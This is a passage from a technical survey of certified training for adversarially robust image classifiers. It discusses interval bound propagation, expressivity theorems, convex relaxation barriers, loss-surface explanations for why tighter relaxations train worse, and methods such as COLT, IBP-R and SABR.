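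In both constructions, the number of neurons grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, even a grid with two steps per coordinate has 3³⁰⁷² rectangles, a number with 1,466 digits.

Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues also proved that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient construction can work for every function. They consider the problem of finding a network's smallest and largest output to within δ, when its inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1. This is trivial if δ is at least 1/2, because 1/2 is always an accurate enough answer for both, but it is NP-hard for any smaller δ. The proof turns a logical formula into a network whose largest output is above 1/2 + δ if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and at most 1/2 − δ if none does. If any network could be efficiently converted into one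 with IBP bounds accurate to δ, running IBP once on the converted network would show whether the formula can be satisfied.

They conclude that building a provably robust network is hard even when a robust one is already available. This is true of converting a robust network into a provably robust one in the worst case, which includes networks that encode logic puzzles and a box that fills the whole input space. The theorem does not show that certified training is hard. That task is easier, because any function that classifies well is acceptable and the bounds need to be good only on small boxes around images.

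### Three points on a line

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, seem to prove the opposite of the existence theorem. Their example has one input and three data points, with −2 and 2 in the negative class and 0 in the positive class. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust at all three for every radius below 1. They prove that there is no ReLU network for which IBP certifies all three points at every such radius.

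The function 1 − |x| classifies the points correctly and is robust at each of them for every radius below 1. When it is written as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), IBP bounds its output by [1 − 2r, 1] on the box [−r, r]. IBP therefore fails to certify the middle point when r ≥ 0.5.

Other networks do better, but none can succeed completely. By a theorem, if a ReLU network takes the same value at several points, some box strictly inside the smallest box containing those points has IBP bounds that include that value. In the example, the network must be negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right, so by continuity it is 0 at −1, and likewise at 1. Some box strictly between −1 and 1 therefore has IBP bounds that include 0, and IBP cannot certify the middle point at any radius large enough to cover that box.

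For any single radius r below 1, however, a small network is enough. Let ramp(x) be 0 up to x = r, rise in a straight line, and stay at 1 from x = 2 − r. Two ReLUs compute it, one inside the other, as in the clip. The network

1/2 − ramp(x) − ramp(−x)

has IBP bounds of exactly 1/2 on the box of radius r around 0, and exactly −1/2 on the boxes around −2 and 2. With r = 0.9, IBP certifies all three points at every radius below 0.95. Choosing r closer to 1 moves this limit closer to 1 but never onto it, and the slope of the ramp, 1/(2 − 2r), grows without bound.

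The two theorems are compatible because Baader, Mirman and Vechev fix the tolerance before choosing a network, while Mirman, Baader and Vechev require a single network to work at every radius up to the point where the classes meet. The margin shrinks to zero there, which leaves no tolerance for error.

Mirman and colleagues present their result as an explanation of why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 had stalled at about 60% while standard accuracy exceeded 95%. This claim seems too strong, because a benchmark fixes one radius, and four ReLUs solve the three-point problem at any fixed radius below 1.

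They also prove a theorem for a fixed radius, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating classes, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each. No such network lets IBP certify ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of these points at radius α. For α = 0.5, this rules out nine or more points. The limit arises because every change of class needs new changes of slope, neurons that have switched on stay on further along the line, and IBP adds up the absolute values of their slopes. A second hidden layer removes the limit for any fixed radius below 1, because the network can then use one ramp for each gap between neighbouring points, however many points there are.

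### Exact bounds with tighter relaxations

Would a better relaxation than IBP allow exact bounds for more functions? Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, answered this for piecewise linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute. They call a relaxation precise for a network if its bounds are exact on every input box. Besides IBP, they studied three kinds of relaxation:

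- DeepPoly, which is mathematically the same as CROWN, bounds each ReLU by one sloping line from above and one from below.
- The triangle relaxation allows all outputs between the ReLU itself and the straight line that joins its end points. No convex relaxation that treats neurons one at a time is tighter.
- Multi-neuron relaxations treat several neurons of a layer together.

In the table, "yes" means that every function in the class has a ReLU network with exact bounds.

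| Relaxation | One input, monotone | One input, convex | One input, any | Several inputs, convex and monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no | no |
| DeepPoly | yes | yes | left open | no |
| Triangle | yes | yes | left open | no |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes | not covered |

With one input, IBP can give exact bounds only for monotone functions, because any other function leaves some value and later returns to it. The triangle relaxation gives exact bounds for the non-monotone function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1]. Its upper lines for the two ReLUs are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1 for every x, so the bounds are [0, 1].

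Tighter relaxations are also exact for more of the networks that encode a given function. A convex function with ten kinks needs a neuron for each, and each neuron can be active to the left or right of its kink. The triangle relaxation is exact for all 1,024 combinations, whereas DeepPoly with a fixed lower slope is exact for only one network of a similar form. Baader, Müller and colleagues therefore hypothesise that training with tighter relaxations could find better networks, if the optimisation difficulties can be overcome.

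With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails on a very simple function, the larger of x and y. The network y + ReLU(x − y) computes it. On the box where both inputs lie in [0, 1], the difference x − y lies in [−1, 1], so the upper line for the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives

max(x, y) ≤ (x + y + 1)/2,

which reaches 3/2 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. At that corner the ReLU's input is 0 and so is its output, but the relaxation allows anything up to 1/2. Since the function is monotone, one could have found its exact range by evaluating it at two corners.

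No other network avoids the problem. Any ReLU network that computes max(x, y) has a small square on the diagonal x = y within which every neuron either never switches or switches exactly on the diagonal. On that square, the proof replaces the network with a single-layer one whose bounds are at least as tight. Its weights have to be those of y + ReLU(x − y), so the upper bound is too high by at least half the side of the square. A larger network can reduce the error by making the square smaller. The existence theorem for IBP also holds for all these tighter relaxations, so here too only exact bounds are impossible.

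### The convex barrier

A multi-neuron relaxation bounds max(x, y) exactly, as Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show on the same network in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. Bounding the ReLU's output jointly with y gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, since x cannot exceed 1. Adding y to both sides gives an upper bound of 1, which is exact. By nesting, they extend this to the largest of any number of inputs between 0 and 1.

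They then proved that such relaxations still fail on some networks, however many neurons of a layer one treats together. A small network from their proof, with one input x in [−1, 1], shows why:

h₁ = x + 1, h₂ = ReLU(x), output = 2|h₁ − 1| + 2|h₂ − 0.5|.

As x increases, the point (h₁, h₂) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1), and the output never falls below 1. A convex set that contains both ends of this bent path also contains the straight line between them, including the point (1, 0.5), where the output would be 0. A relaxation that proceeds layer by layer cannot exclude this point later, so its lower bound is at most 0. Scaling up the last layer makes the error arbitrarily large.

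Relaxations that span several layers have the same weakness. Separating the two parts of the network with enough layers that only copy their input prevents the relaxation from linking the parts directly. Mao, Zhang and Vechev proved that this defeats any relaxation limited to a fixed fraction of the layers, even 99% of them. They call the result a universal convex barrier. It concerns the verification of arbitrary networks, so certified training may still produce a network on which the relaxation works.

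Mao, Zhang and Vechev show that any network has an equivalent one with exact layer-by-layer bounds on a given input region, which they construct by clipping the output at its true minimum and maximum. They concede that this is impractical because these values must be known beforehand, but they present it as a sharp contrast with single-neuron relaxations, which cannot handle even max(x, y). The comparison is uneven because Baader, Müller and colleagues require exact bounds on every box, while the clip provides them for one region. Clipping also works for IBP on a single region. For example, clipping y + ReLU(x − y) at 1 tightens its IBP bounds on the unit square from [0, 2] to the exact [0, 1]. The unclipped version is better evidence for multi-neuron relaxations because, with two inputs, they bound it exactly on every box.

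Splitting the input region into parts also avoids the barrier. A layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation gives exact bounds on any part that remains convex as it passes through the layers. In the worst case, branch and bound needs no more parts with this relaxation than with a single-neuron one, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer than with DeepPoly. In this comparison, however, the single-neuron method must split until every neuron is stable. A robustness verifier can stop splitting a part as soon as its lower bound is above zero, so the practical advantage may be smaller. Each multi-neuron bound also takes much more computation.

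### Network size and gradient training

If an accurate and robust classifier exists, so does an equally accurate network that IBP can certify. IBP-trained networks must therefore lose accuracy for some reason other than the lack of such a network. Baader, Mirman and Vechev suggest that the network may be too small or that the optimiser may fail to find the right weights.

None of these theorems gives a useful estimate of how large a network for images must be. The exponential constructions show only that a certain number of neurons is enough, and the hardness result concerns the time needed to find a network, so a small one might exist but be hard to find.

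The proofs also don't suggest that gradient descent would find such a network. In the construction of Baader, Mirman and Vechev, the bumps for 3,072 inputs have slopes of 16,384 times the number of grid steps per unit, and each bump must be placed exactly. Training starts from random weights with very loose bounds. The convergence theorem of Wang, Shi and colleagues for IBP training covers only wide two-layer networks and small radii. Mao, Zhang and Vechev suggest training with multi-neuron relaxations, which certified-training researchers already use for verification, but leave a practical algorithm to future work.

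## Loss-surface studies: why tighter relaxations train worse

Several groups have trained networks with relaxations that account for cancellation, which IBP ignores. At large perturbation radii, these networks usually turned out worse than those trained with plain IBP. This is unexpected, because IBP training restricts the weights as a result of ignoring cancellation, so a relaxation that accounts for it should restrict them less and preserve more of the network's accuracy.

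### Relaxations that keep track of cancellation

The tighter relaxations in these studies bound each neuron from above and below by linear functions of the previous layer, whereas IBP bounds it by two numbers. To bound an output, one substitutes these functions backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain, and then inserts the limits of the input box. In the earlier example with h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, the substitution cancels x₂, so the bounds on the margin are exact.

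The substitution loses nothing at a stable ReLU. The relaxations differ in how they treat an unstable one, whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0:

- DeepZ places ReLU(z) between two parallel lines, λz and λ(z − l), with slope λ = u/(u − l). The shapes it passes from layer to layer are zonotopes, which are what a linear map makes of a box.
- CROWN, or DeepPoly, has the same upper line. Its lower line is 0 if −l ≥ u and z otherwise, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines.
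- CROWN-IBP takes l and u for the hidden neurons from IBP and applies CROWN only to the final output. Its cost grows linearly with depth, while that of CROWN grows quadratically.
- hBox gives an unstable ReLU the constant limits 0 and u, as IBP does, but handles linear layers and stable ReLUs by substitution.

Of these, only hBox is provably at least as tight as IBP on every network. The others are tighter on typical networks but can give looser individual bounds. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with inputs in [−1, 1] has a true range of [0, 2]. IBP gives [0, 4] and DeepZ gives [−1, 3], so DeepZ's upper bound is tighter than IBP's but its lower bound is looser.

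### The paradox of certified training

Jovanović and colleagues trained one small convolutional network per relaxation on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and certified each with the relaxation used to train it. They computed the tightness scores on a conventionally trained network with the same architecture.

| Relaxation | Tightness | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 95.9 | 86.8 |
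| hBox | 1.76 | 95.1 | 83.7 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 93.4 | 75.4 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 92.5 | 69.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 92.6 | 70.2 |

They call this the paradox of certified training. The tighter relaxations reduce standard accuracy as well as certified accuracy. If looseness were the only source of harmful regularisation, one would expect the opposite. The pattern was much the same on FashionMNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, except on one small network where CROWN-IBP did slightly better than IBP. The 86.8% for IBP is the best of ten runs, which had a mean of 86.1%, while the other relaxations had one run each. This hardly affects the comparison with CROWN, but the gap between IBP and hBox is less certain, since hBox reached 85.9% with half the learning rate.

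A weak verifier does not explain the gap. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) certified all their networks with the same branch-and-bound verifier, yet ordinary training of another small network for MNIST at ε = 0.3 still gave 77.23% certified accuracy with IBP and only 66.69% with DeepPoly.

However, the paradox rarely appears at small radii, as Jovanović and colleagues concede in an appendix. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, a fully connected network trained with DeepZ had a standard accuracy of 98.3% and a certified accuracy of 92.5%, compared with 94.8% and 89.5% for the same network trained with IBP. IBP could not certify any test images for the DeepZ-trained network. It also certified only 0.1% of the images for the convolutional network trained with CROWN, whereas CROWN certified 94.5%. Training that convolutional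 network with IBP instead gave a certified accuracy of 94.6%.

So at this radius, on MNIST, a network can have high certified accuracy even though its IBP bounds are useless. But on the IBP-trained convolutional network at ε = 0.3, IBP certified 86.8% of the images, while CROWN and DeepZ each certified at most 46.7%. Which relaxation is tighter therefore depends on how the network was trained. The remaining question is why tight relaxations lose their advantage as the radius grows.

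### Jumps in the loss

For any fixed set of images, the best possible network under hBox certifies at least as many as the best possible network under IBP, because hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies on the same network. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that gradient descent must be finding worse weights with the tighter relaxation. This doesn't strictly follow, because the theorem is about the number of certified images, whereas training lowers a loss on the training set, and a network with a lower loss could still certify fewer test images. But they also found properties of the loss that would hinder gradient descent, the simplest being that some relaxations make the loss discontinuous.

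One neuron is enough to show this. Take

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1],

where w is the only weight. The input to the ReLU lies in [w − 1, w + 1], so the neuron is unstable for w between −1 and 1. If w ≤ 0, DeepPoly uses the lower line 0, and the lower bound on y is 1. If w > 0, it uses the lower line x + w, which can be as small as w − 1, and the bound is w. The bound is therefore 1 at w = 0 and almost 0 just to the right of it. IBP has no such jump. Its lower bound is ReLU(w − 1) + 1, which is also the exact minimum of y.

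Suppose training minimises DeepPoly's lower bound, starting from w = 0.5. The slope there is 1, so gradient descent decreases w. The loss falls towards 0 until a step takes w below zero, where the loss jumps to 1. The gradient at positive w does not reflect this jump. After the jump the slope is 0, so w stays where it is.

In a large network, CROWN's bounds can jump whenever the lower and upper limits of some neuron, l and u, pass through −l = u. With hBox, the jumps occur at l = 0, when a neuron becomes stable and the bound gets tighter. For example, the difference between two copies of ReLU(x + w) is always 0. As w rises to 1, hBox's lower bound on this difference falls to −2, and at w = 1 it jumps to 0. Jovanović and colleagues proved that the bounds of IBP and DeepZ are always continuous in the weights. DeepZ's bounds are continuous because the slope λ goes smoothly to 1 as l approaches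 0 and to 0 as u approaches 0.

### Sensitivity to small weight changes

DeepZ has no jumps, yet it did no better than CROWN. For this Jovanović and colleagues offer a property that they call sensitivity. They shift the first-layer weights by an amount δ along the gradient and ask what kind of function of δ the output bounds are. With IBP, the bounds are piecewise linear. DeepZ multiplies by λ at every unstable neuron, and since λ is a quotient of bounds that themselves depend on δ, the result is a quotient of polynomials whose degree grows from layer to layer. For L layers, counting linear and ReLU layers separately, with M neurons each, the degree can reach

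2 · 3ᴮ · Mᴮ⁺¹, where B = ⌊L/2⌋ − 1.

For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the degree is 60,000 for DeepZ and CROWN, about 20,000 for CROWN-IBP, which computes λ from IBP bounds, and 1 for IBP and hBox. Functions of high degree can have many local minima in which gradient descent gets stuck.

These are worst-case degrees, and a function of high degree need not be bumpy. The plots in which gradient descent gets stuck come from small random networks that Jovanović and colleagues picked because they illustrated the point best. Their measurements during real training on MNIST are more informative. The hBox loss jumped often at the start, when many neurons were changing between stable and unstable, and less often later. CROWN's loss kept jumping later in training, and DeepZ was highly sensitive from early on.

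IBP is the only one of the five relaxations that is both continuous and insensitive. That fits the ranking, but it could also be a coincidence, since there are so few relaxations and IBP differs from the rest in other ways. Jovanović and colleagues ran a better test by deliberately making IBP worse. In one version they widened the interval before every ReLU by a constant ω on both sides. In another they widened it by an amount that follows a sawtooth between 0 and ω, which makes the bounds tighter than with the constant but discontinuous. A separate parameter sets the number of teeth.

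With ω = 2, again on MNIST at ε = 0.3, the constant widening gave an average certified accuracy of 73.4% over four runs. The sawtooth with the fewest jumps gave 78.3%, so the gain in tightness outweighed the harm from the jumps. Certified accuracy fell to 68.0% with a hundred times as many jumps and to 24.9% with three hundred times as many, and training failed with a thousand times as many. With ω = 0.01, all versions were within one percentage point of each other. Large, frequent jumps can ruin training, but the experiment does not establish how harmful CROWN's own jumps are.

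Repairing the tighter relaxations proved difficult. Always using z as the lower line stops CROWN from switching between lines, but it creates a new jump at u = 0, where the neuron turns off. Using z for neurons that are off as well removes this jump but makes the bounds much looser. Jovanović and colleagues systematically generated many such variants, and none beat IBP.

### Smoothness

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, reached a similar diagnosis by tracking the loss during training. Certified training usually starts with a perturbation radius of zero and gradually raises it to the target. On CIFAR-10 with a target of 8/255, DeepZ and CROWN-IBP had a lower training loss than IBP while the radius was small, as expected from their tighter bounds, but IBP had the lower loss by the end. Since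 this reversal appeared in the training loss, poor generalisation to new images cannot be the whole explanation for why tighter relaxations train worse.

They also measured how much the loss varies along each gradient step and how much the gradient changes from one step to the next. Both were small for IBP throughout and much larger for the tighter relaxations. If the gradient changes a lot within a single step, it is a poor predictor of how that step will change the loss.

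Their theory starts from the final bound on each output, which for all these methods has the form g·x′ + b for a perturbed input x′. Its maximum over the box is

g·x + ε‖g‖₁ + b,

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g. Both g and b depend on the weights. IBP bounds everything by constants, so g is zero. Lee and colleagues proved an upper limit on the change in the loss gradient between two weight settings. It includes one term for how strongly g depends on the weights and another for how abruptly that dependence changes, and for IBP both terms vanish.

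The theorem explains less than it seems to, because it assumes that b is smooth in the weights. In IBP, b is the whole bound, so the theorem largely assumes that IBP is smooth. Jovanović and colleagues add that hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP violate the assumption because their bounds are discontinuous.

As a test, Lee and colleagues designed a relaxation meant to be both tight and smooth. It follows CROWN-IBP, except that one gradient step sets the slope of each lower line to reduce the loss. Most slopes end up at zero, which makes g depend on fewer neurons. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for their smaller network, converted from the published error rates.

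| Radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP | DeepZ | Tight and smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 44.61 | 49.85 | 51.50 | 50.58 |
| 4/255 | 37.20 | 35.53 | 38.12 | 38.48 |
| 6/255 | 31.21 | 28.96 | 30.97 | 33.10 |
| 8/255 | 29.05 | 24.63 | 26.98 | 30.30 |
| 16/255 | 21.74 | 15.58 | 17.93 | 22.13 |

DeepZ is almost seven points ahead of IBP at 2/255 and almost four behind at 16/255. The new relaxation is close to the best at 2/255 and leads from 4/255 upwards, though its lead over IBP at the largest radius is only 0.4 points. A variant with all lower slopes fixed at zero was smoother but looser and did worse, so smoothness alone is not enough.

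Lee and colleagues compared training with the CROWN-IBP bound throughout to a schedule that starts with that bound and shifts gradually to pure IBP, which Zhang and colleagues, who introduced CROWN-IBP, had used. On a deeper network, the shift to IBP raised certified accuracy from 26.66% to 33.06% at 8/255 but lowered it from 53.78% to 47.74% at 2/255. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain at 8/255 to the smoother IBP loss. But IBP also restricts the weights more, and large radii may require that. Separating the two explanations would require making the loss of a tight relaxation smooth without using IBP.

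### What is proved about IBP training

The evidence that IBP is easy to optimise is mostly empirical. The theorem of Wang and colleagues, by which IBP training of a wide two-layer network converges to zero robust training error, has demanding assumptions:

- The classification task has two classes, and training changes only the first layer. The weights of the second layer stay at their random initial values of 1 and −1.
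- Gradient descent takes infinitely small steps.
- No two training inputs can be made parallel by perturbing them within the radius.
- The radius is at most of the order of δ²λ₀²/(d^2.5 · n³), where d is the number of input coordinates, n the number of training examples and δ the accepted probability of failure. The number λ₀ is positive and measures how differently the training examples act on the weights.

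For images of 784 pixels and 10,000 training examples, the denominator is about 1.7 · 10¹⁹. The last step of the proof actually gives n⁴, which makes it even larger. The theorem leaves constants unspecified, but no plausible values would bring the permitted radius near 0.1. For larger radii than the theorem permits, the proof gives no guarantee at any width.

Wang and colleagues trained two-layer networks to tell the digits 2 and 5 apart. At ε = 0.04, the training error was still far from zero with 80,000 hidden neurons, and at larger radii the networks stayed at chance level. The schedule is partly responsible for this failure, because they kept the radius fixed from the start, whereas practical IBP training raises it gradually. There is no matching theorem for DeepPoly or DeepZ, so the result cannot show that IBP is easier to train than they are.

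### Smoothing the loss directly

Balauca and colleagues smoothed the loss and left the relaxation alone. Their method, Gaussian loss smoothing, replaces the loss at weights θ with its average over random weights nearby,

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + e), with e drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

L_σ is provably continuous and infinitely differentiable, provided that L does not grow too fast. If the weights stay within a bounded region, its slope is also bounded. Its local minima are shallower than those of L, so gradient descent can escape poor ones.

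In the one-neuron example, the slope of the smoothed bound works out as

Φ(w/σ) − φ(w/σ)/σ,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ the probability below a given value. Let σ be 0.25. At w = −0.25, where the original bound is flat, the slope is now about −0.81, so gradient descent moves w back to the right. It comes to rest near w = 0.28, where the smoothed bound has its minimum of about 0.43. The original bound gets lower the closer w comes to zero from the right, so smoothing has also moved the target. A larger σ moves it further, and a very large one flattens the loss until there is nothing left to follow.

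For a real network, nobody can compute the average exactly. Balauca and colleagues estimate it in two ways. One is PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration), which draws random weight changes e, evaluates the loss at θ + e and θ − e, and moves the weights along each e in proportion to the difference. PGPE needs no gradients, so it works with relaxations that are not differentiable. But each direction takes two evaluations, so 256 evaluations test only 128 directions in a network with thousands of weights. Training a network of 5,200 weights on MNIST with DeepPoly took 3.6 GPU-hours per epoch, or about 540 in total. IBP trains a network thirty times that size in ten minutes on one GPU of the same type.

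RGS (randomised gradient smoothing) averages ordinary gradients at a few randomly changed weight settings. Two are enough in practice, so it needs only twice the compute of DeepPoly training, and on a mid-sized network it needs about 40 times less than PGPE. However, it does not smooth jumps. In the one-neuron example, the ordinary slope is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so its average is Φ(w/σ), which lacks the term −φ/σ that represents the jump. At w = −0.25 the averaged slope is +0.16, so gradient descent moves w further in the wrong direction. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS is not guaranteed to find the minimum of a discontinuous loss, and justify it by its results.

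### DeepPoly under smoothing

The table gives certified accuracy for a small three-layer network, with ordinary gradients and with PGPE.

| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary | DeepPoly, ordinary | IBP, PGPE | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 87.02 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.00 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 34.09 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 21.75 | 22.19 |

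IBP outperforms DeepPoly in all four settings with ordinary gradients, and the order reverses under PGPE. This is the best evidence that the shape of the loss contributes to the paradox, especially on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where DeepPoly gains 7.6 points. However, part of the reversal comes from IBP getting worse. At 8/255, DeepPoly also loses accuracy under PGPE, and IBP trained with ordinary gradients remains well ahead of both PGPE results. Unlike the gradient runs, the PGPE runs started from adversarially trained networks. These networks usually have very loose IBP bounds, and PGPE may have been too slow to tighten them in time.

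PGPE also allowed training with α-CROWN, a still tighter relaxation that adjusts the lower slopes for each input. On a network of 1,100 weights, it certified 85.15% of MNIST images at ε = 0.1, compared with 85.00% for DeepPoly. Balauca and colleagues regard this as confirmation that tighter relaxations are better, but a difference of 0.15 points is too small to support that conclusion.

RGS made larger networks possible. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Balauca and colleagues compared it with MTL-IBP and SABR, two strong methods that use interval bounds only in part, and tuned both for the same architectures. Their wider five-layer network, CNN5-L, with about 1.25 million weights, reached 72.64% standard and 59.34% certified accuracy with DeepPoly and RGS, against 70.60% and 56.36% with MTL-IBP. At this radius, a tight relaxation improved both accuracies, as one would hope from weaker regularisation.

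Smoothing accounts for only part of the improvement over IBP. Balauca and colleagues also trained the narrower five-layer network, CNN5, using DeepPoly with ordinary gradients. Certified accuracy was 45.36% with IBP, 53.16% with unsmoothed DeepPoly and 54.91% with RGS, so changing the relaxation added 7.8 percentage points and smoothing added 1.75. MTL-IBP reached 53.81%. The paradox did not appear on this network, since the tighter relaxation outperformed IBP even without smoothing.

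It is also unclear why RGS helps, since it leaves the jumps in place. It may make the loss less sensitive, or the random weight changes may act as a mild regulariser. The noise is unlikely to help in general, because on the three-layer network for MNIST at ε = 0.1, RGS raised DeepPoly from 90.04% to 91.88% but lowered IBP from 91.23% to 90.46%.

The comparison with MTL-IBP uses the same architecture for both methods but different amounts of computation. Training CNN5 on CIFAR-10 took about 350 GPU-hours with DeepPoly and RGS and a little over three with MTL-IBP. In 350 GPU-hours, one could train a much larger network with MTL-IBP, and the best published results come from a seven-layer network with about 17 million weights. DeepPoly needed too much computation for Balauca and colleagues to train that network, so their experiments don't show whether DeepPoly would keep its advantage on it.

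### Large radii

Smoothing also failed to make DeepPoly competitive on the five-layer network at 8/255. CNN5 reached 25.25% certified accuracy with DeepPoly and RGS, compared with 29.12% with IBP and 29.62% with MTL-IBP. When Balauca and colleagues started from the IBP-trained network and continued with DeepPoly and RGS, standard accuracy rose from 41.05% to 41.66% and certified accuracy from 29.12% to 29.25%. At this radius, DeepPoly can apparently maintain or slightly improve the accuracy of a well-trained network, but it does not reach that accuracy without the IBP-trained starting point.

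Balauca and colleagues speculate that large radii create many more unstable neurons, which makes certification exponentially harder, and that DeepPoly regularises too weakly to prevent this. Strong regularisation would then be necessary for the proof, though perhaps not for robustness. Their own figures fit this explanation poorly. The network trained from scratch with DeepPoly and RGS had an adversarial accuracy of 25.93%, and the verifier certified nearly every image that withstood the attack. The IBP-trained network withstood the attack on 29.14% of the images, so the DeepPoly network was less robust. Its standard accuracy, 40.10%, was also slightly lower.

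If DeepPoly had regularised too little, the network should have had higher standard accuracy and many robust images that the verifier could not certify. The result looks more like poor optimisation that smoothing did not fix, or a different restriction on the weights that reduces accuracy at least as much as IBP's does. Zhang and colleagues had earlier conjectured that tight relaxations over-regularise, and the low standard accuracies of CROWN and DeepZ on MNIST at ε = 0.3 are consistent with that.

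## Training objectives that use interval bounds only in part

Smoothing helped DeepPoly at small radii but did not make it competitive at large ones. Most successful methods since 2020 have instead kept IBP, whose loss is easy to minimise with gradient descent, and reduced its influence on the weights. Some use IBP only in a penalty term or only for the first few layers. Others apply it to a small part of the perturbation box or give it a small share of the loss.

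None of the resulting losses is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. The certificates are still valid because they come from running a sound verifier on the trained network.

A small network helps to compare the methods. It extends the earlier example of cancelling hidden values:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂, z = (h₁ + h₂)/4, margin = 1.5 − ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z),

with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Since z equals x₁/2, the margin is 1.5 − |x₁|/2, and its smallest value is 1. IBP goes wrong twice. It puts z in [−1, 1] instead of [−0.5, 0.5], and it then allows ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) to be 1 at the same time. The resulting lower bound is −0.5, so the IBP loss treats this robust input as a misclassified one.

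### COLT: attacks inside a relaxation

COLT (convex layer-wise adversarial training), which Balunovic and Vechev introduced in 2020, attacks hidden layers as well as the input. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, describe how it trains a network in stages:

1. Train the whole network against attacks on the input, with a penalty on unstable neurons in the next layer.
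2. Freeze the first layer. For each image, compute a zonotope that contains everything this layer can output over the perturbation box.
3. Run PGD inside the zonotope, and train the remaining layers on the point it finds.
4. Freeze the next layer and continue in the same way.

The loss in step 3 approximates the worst-case loss over the zonotope. It can exceed the true worst case because the zonotope may contain points that no permitted input produces, or fall below it because PGD may miss the worst point in the zonotope. We don't know which error is larger for a given image, so the loss is not a guaranteed upper or lower bound on the true worst case. In the small network, a zonotope preserves the cancellation between h₁ and h₂, so an attack on z searches exactly [−0.5, 0.5] and finds the true margin of 1.

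Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* that COLT never trains the frozen layers to have precise bounds, and only trains the later layers to tolerate the imprecision. Verifiers that need little compute therefore fail on the finished network, so Balunovic and Vechev had to use mixed-integer linear programming. Training was also slow, taking almost two days for a four-layer network.

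Fan and Li observed in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) that when the relaxation is loose, an attack easily finds harmful points far from its boundary. Training against those points does not push the network to tighten the relaxation. Their method, AdvIBP, therefore minimises the IBP loss together with the loss on these hidden-layer attacks.

### IBP-R: a penalty on relaxation area

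IBP-R replaces COLT's stages with a single objective. For each image, De Palma and colleagues add up three terms:

- the loss at an attacked point, which PGD looks for in a box larger than the one that the verifier will later use
- ρ times the sum, over all unstable neurons, of ½ · (−l) · u, where l and u are the IBP limits on the neuron's input
- a small multiple of the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

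The expression ½ · (−l) · u is the area of the triangle relaxation of an unstable ReLU with input bounds l and u. A neuron with bounds −1 and 1 adds 0.5 to the penalty, one with bounds −0.1 and 1.9 adds 0.095, and one with bounds 0.5 and 2.5 adds nothing, although all three intervals are equally wide. The penalty thus discourages instability more than width, so a network can have wide IBP bounds and only a small penalty if few of the intervals contain zero.

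The first term approximates the worst-case loss with the loss at a single point in an enlarged box (4.2/255 for a target of 2/255). The larger box is meant to make the network robust somewhat beyond the target box and easier to verify, but a worse point may still exist inside the target box. The penalty does not correct this because it measures the looseness of the relaxation, not the loss. The objective does not use the IBP bounds on the final margins.

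IBP-R also drops the penalty for any image on which the attack succeeds. This is sensible because a verifier needs tight relaxations only to prove robustness, and can refute it with a counterexample. The rule is imprecise, however, because the attack uses an enlarged box. An image may be robust at 2/255 and still have its penalty dropped because an attack succeeds at 4.2/255.

On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, IBP-R reached 61.97% certified accuracy in less than a third of COLT's training time. At 8/255, both methods certified about 28% of the images, roughly seven percentage points less than plain IBP training.

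### SABR: interval bounds on a small box

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, put IBP back into the classification loss but applied it to a small box. Their method, SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), has one main parameter, λ, between 0 and 1:

1. Run PGD over the whole perturbation box and keep the point with the highest loss.
2. Move this point just far enough towards the original image that a box of radius λε around it fits inside the perturbation box.
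3. Compute the IBP loss for the small box.

With λ = 1 this is ordinary IBP training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training.

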